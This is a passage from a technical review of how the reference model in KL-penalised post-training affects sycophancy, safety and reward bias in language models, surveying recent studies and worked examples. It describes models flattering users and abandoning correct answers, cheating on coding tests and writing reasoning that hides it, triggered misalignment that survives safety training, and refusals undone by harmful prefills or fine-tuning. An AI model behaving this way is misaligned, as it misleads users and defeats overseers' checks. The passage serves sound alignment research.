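A cap at the reference's level helps little if the reference is already sycophantic, and early studies disagreed about whether it is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues found the same agreement in large base models from Google, but found that instruction tuning increased it.

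OpenAI's base models behaved differently. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, reports that two of them, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is neutral. Rewording the prompt changed the figures only to 57% and 53%. The results may differ because the model Perez and colleagues counted as having no RLHF had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, so it wasn't a pure base model.

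In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open model families for sycophancy at each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals. The Perez test measures agreement with a user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how often a model validates users, accepts their assumptions or avoids direct guidance when they ask for advice. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

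| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
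| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every comparison, the SFT model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

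On the Perez test, the SFT version of SmolLM3 agrees with users 92% of the time. If a KL penalty uses this model as its reference, a correction that stops at the reference's level would still leave a model that agrees with users about that often.

However, the 92% figure overstates SFT's share, because a neutral model would score 50% on the Perez test, not zero. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above at the end. This means 68% of its final excess over neutral was already present after SFT, compared with 85% when scores are measured from zero. Most of the later increase, 11.7 points, came from the last stage, which used verifiable rewards and no human preferences. Checking mathematics or code seems unlikely to favour agreement with a user's politics, so this rise probably has another cause, perhaps an effect of the shared parameters.

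Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from those disagreeing, and checked that pushing the model along this direction changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all from SFT, which contained between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the direction more than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' account would predict. These are correlations, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that a high score proves a dataset caused the behaviour.

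Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. A reward for agreement could therefore have made an earlier model sycophantic, and the next model's reference could have learned sycophancy from that model's answers. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out because the stronger models' training recipes are secret.

### Accepting a claim and giving in to an objection

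Yao and colleagues think the early studies conflicted because sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". It may also give an answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test both behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models.

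For the first behaviour, they separated two quantities that a count of changed answers combines. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one before anyone makes a suggestion, and the push is how far the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Every base model already responded to claims, and it ranked their sources broadly as the released models trained from it would. For example, a professor's statement moved it more than a statement from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family on four datasets, and the base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer by between about two and twenty, so released models often changed fewer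 answers even when a claim moved them just as much. Fewer changed answers are therefore weak evidence that training has reduced a model's deference.

The tendency to give in to an objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even at the same level of certainty. On the questions where their certainty was lowest, most released models gave up more than half of their correct answers. When the objection named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came with the original question.

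This second behaviour comes from post-training but not necessarily from human preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

SycEval seems to contradict this, because Yang and colleagues' base models scored higher on it than their SFT models did. This is probably because SycEval's rebuttals offer arguments and citations. A base model that treats text in its prompt as evidence could accept such a rebuttal and still ignore a bare objection. The formats also differ. Yao and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, while Yang and colleagues had another model judge longer replies. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

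### Preference data with no visible flattery

The strongest evidence that preference training itself can create sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

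Nothing in the DPO data appeared to explain the increase in sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. A judge model labeled 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. By these measures the data slightly discouraged sycophancy, so raters' preference for agreement can't explain the increase.

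Blank and colleagues traced it to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. If p_C and p_R are the two models' distributions, the reward that best explains such labels is log(p_C/p_R), and the ideal DPO policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × ( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )^(1/β).

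Anything the first model does more often than the second therefore earns reward, even if nobody wanted it. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same starting model and texts, so this is good evidence that the labels caused the difference. The SFT model's rate was 12%, so preference training can reduce a flaw far below the reference's level as well as raise it.

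The covariance formula still holds here if r is the reward that DPO implies. But a developer who checked only whether the preferred answers agreed with users would have missed the problem, because the data barely covered the prompts where sycophancy later appeared. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples, and sycophancy hardly changed, so the signal seems to be a slight tendency across the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the contrast with the rejected answers.

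Yang and colleagues saw OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers rise by only 3.3 points at the same stage. Their SFT model already abandoned 60.5% of its correct answers, probably because their rebuttals were more persuasive, so the changes in the two experiments start from different baselines. In both experiments, preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give in and Tülu 3 slightly less likely to. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu's preference data with answers from the same two Qwen models, its rate more than doubled too. Much of these models' agreement with opinions and flattery in advice thus comes from the SFT reference, but the choice of preference data can greatly change how readily they give in.

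### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A failure in a commercial model suggests that sycophancy comes from the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

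OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a later account, in which OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, that signal had previously kept sycophancy in check. Some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of positive results from trials with users.

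With several rewards, the change in a trait at large β is roughly the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward, divided by β. If the primary reward discouraged sycophancy and the ratings encouraged it, shifting weight to the ratings could turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase, even with the same reference. OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern, but it is the company's own diagnosis and not a controlled comparison.

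### Reward models with inherited values

So far this section has treated the reference and the reward as separate possible sources of sycophancy, but both often derive from the same language model. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's leanings survive in the reward model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

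In one study, ten leading open reward models, all based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models from which the reward models were built showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

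The researchers then trained their own reward models from each family on identical data. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's language abilities.

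If the policy and the reward model come from the same model family, the same leaning can enter the tilted distribution through both π_ref and r. Lowering β amplifies the contribution from r, much as it does when raters favour text that is likely under the reference. A developer who lowers β to move away from the base model's values could therefore strengthen them.

Christian and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and one-word answers are a narrow test. Shapira and colleagues' three reward models had different architectures but gave agreeing answers higher scores on a similar share of prompts. The common cause may therefore be human judgments rather than the base models. However, all three models scored the same answers, so a difference in style between the agreeing answers and the others could also explain the similarity.

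### Correcting one bias and feeding another

When a developer finds that a reward favours some unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to penalise that trait. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can move the problem elsewhere. The covariance formula explains why. If the developer subtracts λ times an answer's length L from the reward, then at large β the change in any other trait g is approximately

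( Cov_{π_ref}(g, r) − λ Cov_{π_ref}(g, L) ) / β.

The penalty therefore promotes whatever traits tend to come with short answers under the reference. Confidence is probably one of them, because expressing doubt takes extra words.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a KL penalty at β = 0.02 and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each run four times. The table compares the runs with no length penalty and those with the 8-point penalty.

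| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the correction a success. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which makes the length penalty the likely cause. The KL penalty was present throughout and didn't prevent the damage, but it was very weak relative to the length penalty. At this β, saving ten tokens under the strongest length penalty would multiply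 an answer's odds by e⁴⁰ at the ideal optimum.

The rate at which the model gave in to users didn't change significantly in these runs, but length and sycophancy can be related. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement on prompts like these.

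A penalty on agreement could have side effects too. Suppose an agreement detector misclassifies the warm correction in the four-answer example as agreement, and a developer subtracts the 0.59 calculated earlier from its reward. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of the plain correction over the warm one by 3.3, so the plain one goes from two-thirds as common as the warm one to more than twice as common. The model becomes curter, and the developer sees a fall in measured sycophancy.

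Whether a correction backfires also depends on the reference, because the covariances are averages over the reference's answers. Lamparth and colleagues construct four references for which the same correction to the same reward has different outcomes: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a shift to another bias, and a loss of quality from correcting too much. Every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend training or selecting answers with at least two reference models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias, and none had reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias.

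## Whether the anchor preserves safe behaviour or only its appearance

A safety-trained model refuses dangerous requests and avoids harmful advice. When a developer trains it further, a KL penalty toward the safe version might preserve these habits. A penalty toward an unsafe reference might likewise preserve its dangerous habits. Both claims are hard to test because a model can pass every standard test and still behave badly in situations the tests leave out.

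### Safe and unsafe starting points

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen models gave harmful answers before and after further training on mathematics or programming. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests. Cells with two figures show results from two different training runs.

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
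|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5%, 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9%, 17.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 38.0%, 52.6% | – |

After reinforcement learning, the fairly safe models were still fairly safe, and the least safe model improved but remained the most dangerous. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all the runs and five sets of requests, and Cho and colleagues conclude that this kind of training maintains safety. But the whole fall comes from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the requests in the table, the share of harmful answers rose in all the other runs, and the largest model's rise of 5.8 points is about four times its standard error.

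Their theory uses the same covariance formula for safety that Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy. Under this formula, ideal training leaves safety unchanged if safety is independent of correctness. However, the formula guarantees this only for the training prompts, which were mathematics and programming problems, and not for other prompts, such as dangerous requests.

The penalty probably didn't contribute much either. In the runs that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was at most 0.001, which is small enough to allow almost any change, and they didn't compare these with runs that had no penalty. A more likely explanation is that reinforcement learning on one task tends to disturb unrelated behaviour very little, as was the case for skills in the experiments on forgetting.

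### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Supervised fine-tuning can do much more damage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of either insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added β times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same examples, to the usual fine-tuning loss. They then asked each model 24 general questions, plus questions on the subject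 of its training, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions: no penalty | General questions: β = 0.1 | Trained subject: no penalty | Trained subject: β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

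The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset. The result was similar for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on legal advice, where the penalty cut general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8%. But the penalty also removed much of what the models learned from the examples. On the medical data, a penalty weight of β = 0.03 cut general misalignment to 10.3% without reducing bad medical advice. Raising the weight to β = 0.3 eliminated general misalignment but left bad medical advice in only 6.6% of answers. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

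A penalty that stops a model from learning bad advice might also stop a customer from teaching it something harmless that is just as unlike its previous behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues therefore trained the model on algebra problems that redefined the operators, such as by swapping plus and times. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 30% to 38% of these problems correctly. With the penalty, it scored 1% or lower. Yet the penalty didn't interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. Perhaps the original model was uncertain about Faroese, whereas in algebra it was confident of an answer that the new rules made wrong.

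The failure in algebra is more complete than we would expect from the loss formula. Suppose the loss and the penalty are both averages per token, the original model gives the right next token a probability of 1%, and the examples always contain that token. At β = 0.1, the best compromise between the loss and the penalty gives the right token a probability above 90%, whichever direction of KL the software uses. Training may have ended before reaching this compromise, or the software may have weighted the penalty more heavily than β implies.

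The KL penalty did less harm in reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. A small Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% at β = 0.1, but fell to 61% at β = 1.

Kaczér and colleagues also got strong results with an alternative to the KL penalty. They mixed in 5% more examples of safe, ordinary answers, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability. This removed 94% of general misalignment on average and didn't interfere with the algebra, but the models gave more incoherent answers than they did with the KL penalty.

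Shorter or gentler training may provide some of the penalty's benefit. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that models mastered the new task before becoming misaligned. Lowering GPT-4o's learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and preserved 97.7% of its task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and recovery from it depended heavily on superficial features of the data, such as response length, so the exact percentages in such experiments may not carry over to other datasets.

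The protection may also be temporary. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty was enough to make the misalignment general. This suggests that the penalised model was still close to being misaligned, even though its answers looked safe.

### Moving the penalty to where safety matters

The algebra model failed because the penalty applied to the same examples it was supposed to learn from. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead measures the divergence on a separate set of safety prompts. A model can then freely change how it does algebra, as long as it still responds to dangerous requests as the reference does. Alignment researchers who tried a similar penalty on about 300 general examples found that it prevented emergent misalignment better than adding the same examples to the training data. The comparison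 wasn't quite fair, because the example answers came from elsewhere, while the penalty used the original model's own probabilities.

Other methods vary the penalty by token or over time. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) gives more weight to tokens related to safety. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a strong penalty and lets it decay. It targets subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, all these methods need someone to decide which prompts, tokens or stages of training matter for safety.

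### Refusals a few tokens deep

The case for weighting particular tokens comes largely from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of harmful answers. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. Safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot".

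Opening with a refusal was nearly enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started the chat model's answer with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time. The refusal opening was also easy to train away. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

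A penalty on whole answers is a poor guard against this kind of change. The divergence between two models is a sum over tokens:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_t E_{y∼π}[ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) || π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ],

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. Suppose a safe reference begins with a refusal 98% of the time and complies with the request otherwise. A policy that reverses these proportions adds 3.7 nats at the first token and nothing afterwards, because it can continue each answer exactly as the reference would. Over 300 tokens, that is an average of only 0.012 nats per token, yet the model has gone from almost always refusing to almost always complying.

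The penalty would protect safe behaviour better if the reference could also return to a refusal after starting to comply. If it had a 5% chance of doing so at each of the next 100 tokens, a policy that never did so would add about five nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for abandoning refusals would rise from 0.37 to about 0.88.

The sum over tokens also helps explain why safety training is shallow when it starts from an unsafe reference. If the reward strongly favours safe answers, the tilted distribution should recover even after a harmful opening, because the reward applies to the whole answer. But training computes the reward and penalty only on answers the policy gives. If one answer in 10,000 opens harmfully, failing to recover from those openings barely lowers the objective, so training does little to correct the failure. Qi and colleagues make the same point about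 RLHF in general.

One of the two remedies was to fine-tune with a tight constraint on the first five tokens and a loose one on the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples this way, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.6% of dangerous requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Performance on harmless tasks usually fell only slightly, though Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on grade-school mathematics. This remedy protects the model's shallow safety but does not extend it to later tokens.

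The other remedy was to train the model on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This reduced the rate of harmful continuations after a five-token opening from 42% to 2.8%. A reference model trained this way should be a better anchor, although Qi and colleagues found it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond, and most of the change from training occurs in that assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and very little on general ones. Safety training therefore doesn't have to be shallow. But a large divergence late in an answer shows only that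 the model has changed there, and a new format or style of reasoning could also cause it. Direct tests of whether a model recovers from a harmful opening are better evidence.

### Tendencies that later training doesn't reach

An unsafe tendency can survive because no training prompt brings it out. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, as a developer might to repair a damaged model. Even after 10,000 conversations, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code data, for example with a request to format the answer as a Python string.

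Mixing the good and bad examples together had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 22.3% of questions with the coding format. In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

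Dubiński and colleagues showed that such tendencies can survive without a KL penalty, so a developer who suspects that the reference has a hidden flaw can't expect to remove it just by lowering β. Their experiments had no anchor, so they don't show that an anchor preserves these tendencies.

Suppose a cue that triggers bad behaviour appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, and a developer trains on 50,000. The chance that the cue never appears in training is 61%. If it doesn't appear, neither the reward nor the penalty acts on the behaviour directly, and the behaviour will probably persist unless training on other prompts happens to change it. If the developer finds the cue and includes it in training, the behaviour becomes an ordinary flaw, and the odds formula gives the reward needed to suppress it, but the cue is hard to find. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues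 in which deliberately planted behaviours of this kind survived both RLHF and safety training designed to expose them.

### Cheating under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can also teach a safe model to cheat if the reward has flaws, and the evidence that a KL penalty prevents this is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from an AI judge, both without a KL penalty and with four penalty strengths (β) from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar degree at every setting.

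The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models on coding problems where they could pass the tests by cheating, although their instructions forbade it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reported results for four open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The models learned to cheat at most of the KL penalty weights used (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). Misalignment on other tests was often lower with a penalty. With one style of prompt, the larger Olmo model's rate was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1, a value tried only on that model. But the smaller Olmo model's rate was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In June, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, which compared β = 0 with β = 0.02 using three random seeds for the larger Olmo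 model and one for Qwen2.5-32B. With the penalty, the models' written reasoning described their actions less faithfully. Qwen's rate of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. Models that reasoned faithfully about cheating had roughly three times the misalignment rate of those that didn't.

The researchers' leading explanation is that the penalty kept the reasoning close to the reference's while the reward changed the action. When they applied the penalty only to the final code, unfaithfulness roughly halved. The odds formula implies that lowering β wouldn't make the reasoning more faithful at the ideal optimum, because a cheating answer gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning matches its action.

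The lower misalignment rates aren't clear evidence that the anchor preserved safe values. When the researchers kept the KL penalty but also rewarded faithful reasoning, misalignment was again significantly higher. They suspect that models which cheat without reasoning about it have memorised a few tricks and learned less that carries over to other situations.

Golechha and colleagues describe the follow-up as preliminary and haven't established the mechanism. The problems allowed only a few kinds of cheating, which were easy to memorise, and they don't know whether leading developers use KL penalties in this kind of training. They also warn that misalignment may be harder to detect in models that don't reason openly about their goals, so part of the apparent improvement with the penalty could be due to undetected misalignment.

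## How the choice of reference shapes the final model

A developer who dislikes what a KL penalty preserves can change the reference instead of loosening the penalty. Suppose the reference model in the four-answer example is fine-tuned on better data, so that it agrees with the false statement in 15% of its answers instead of 40%. The rewards are unchanged, and β is still 0.5.

| Answer | First reference | Optimum | Second reference | Optimum |
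|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.5 | 0.585 |
| Warm correction | 0.3 | 0.463 | 0.3 | 0.351 |
| Agreement | 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The optimal policy now agrees with the user about 6% of the time, down from 23%. To reach 6% with the first reference, the developer would have to reduce β to about 0.2, which would leave the policy 0.47 nats from its reference instead of 0.09. But the new reference also has the unintended effect of making plain corrections more common than warm ones.

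As far as the optimum is concerned, replacing reference A with reference B is the same as adding a term to the reward:

π_B exp(r/β) = π_A exp( [ r + β log(π_B/π_A) ] / β ).

In the example, the odds of agreement against correction are 4.3 times lower under the second reference. At β = 0.5, this has the same effect as a reward difference of 0.5 × log 4.3, or about 0.73. At β = 0.001, the equivalent reward difference is only 0.0015, so a clear difference in reward would outweigh it. If the reward doesn't depend on a trait, though, the reference determines how common the trait is at any β above zero.

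### Base, fine-tuned and safety-trained references

Qi and colleagues reported that the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests and the chat model to 1.5%. For a reward to bring the base model's rate down to the chat model's, it would have to be about 5β higher for safe answers than for harmful ones, which is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.001.

A later checkpoint isn't always the better reference. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the base version of SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions less often than the SFT version did, though it gave in to arguments more often. A base model is also an awkward anchor for a chatbot because it may continue a question with more questions. If it answers directly 20% of the time, raising that to 99% takes a reward gap of about 6β between direct answers and other responses. Some of the training then goes into teaching a format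 that an SFT reference already has.

### A stronger model as the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one from the Mistral family and Tulu 2, on 64,000 preference pairs. They first used each model as its own reference, as is usual, and varied β. In the table, the score is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4's answers that the model won, adjusted for length. "Ordering" is the share of test pairs for which the model gave the better answer the higher probability.

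| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ordering | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 used in both models' original recipes. Values slightly below the best ones clearly hurt performance. The ordering column shows how strongly the reference influences the model. At β = 0.1, the reward implied by Mistral's training ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but the model itself still favoured the worse answer in about half of them, because the reference's odds outweighed what the model had learned. Smaller values of β also made answers longer, because the largest average change was a drop in the probability of the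 token that ends an answer.

Liu and colleagues then kept the same starting models but used stronger reference models. The table shows the score at the best β for each pair of starting and reference models.

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (scores 20.6) | Llama 3 70B Instruct (scores 34.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

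A stronger reference helped in two cases and hurt in two. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Both Mistral models come from the same base, and Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2. The explanation is plausible, but four combinations can't establish it, and they had no measure of compatibility that would have predicted the results. Even the clearest success has limited practical use, because the trained Mistral model scored slightly below its reference, a model of the same size that a developer could have used instead.

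*Pre-DPO* gets a better reference without an outside model. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train a model once, go back to the original weights, and train again on the same data with the first result as the reference. Their reasoning starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, in which each preference pair has the weight

λ = σ( β log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) − β log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) ).

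If the policy and the reference are identical at the start, λ is 0.5 for every pair. With an already trained reference, λ differs between pairs from the first step. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting policy assigns equal probability to both answers in each pair. A pair's weight is then 0.73 if the reference's log-probability is 10 nats higher for the better answer than for the worse one, and 0.27 if it is 10 nats lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned, and gives less weight to pairs that may be mislabelled or too hard.

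The table shows length-adjusted win rates. SimPO is a preference method that uses no reference. The columns headed "Second run" show the results when the model from the preceding column served as the reference.

| Starting model | DPO | Second run | SimPO | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
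| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Extra training doesn't explain the gains, since two passes of ordinary DPO gave the two Llama models scores of 11.0 and 35.2, about the same as one pass. A looser anchor doesn't explain them either. At the ideal optimum, DPO at β₁ followed by a second run at β₂ is equivalent to a single run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For the first Llama model, β₁ was 0.005 and β₂ was 0.05, so the effective β fell only from 0.005 to about 0.0045. The ideal optimum was almost the same and the score still rose, which suggests that the reference affects how training uses its data as well as which optimum it moves toward.

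The benefit depends on the data. Pan and colleagues split the preference pairs into halves and trained a smaller Qwen model on each. Using a reference already trained on the same half raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9 for one half, but only from 13.9 to 14.1 for the other.

### Resetting the reference during training

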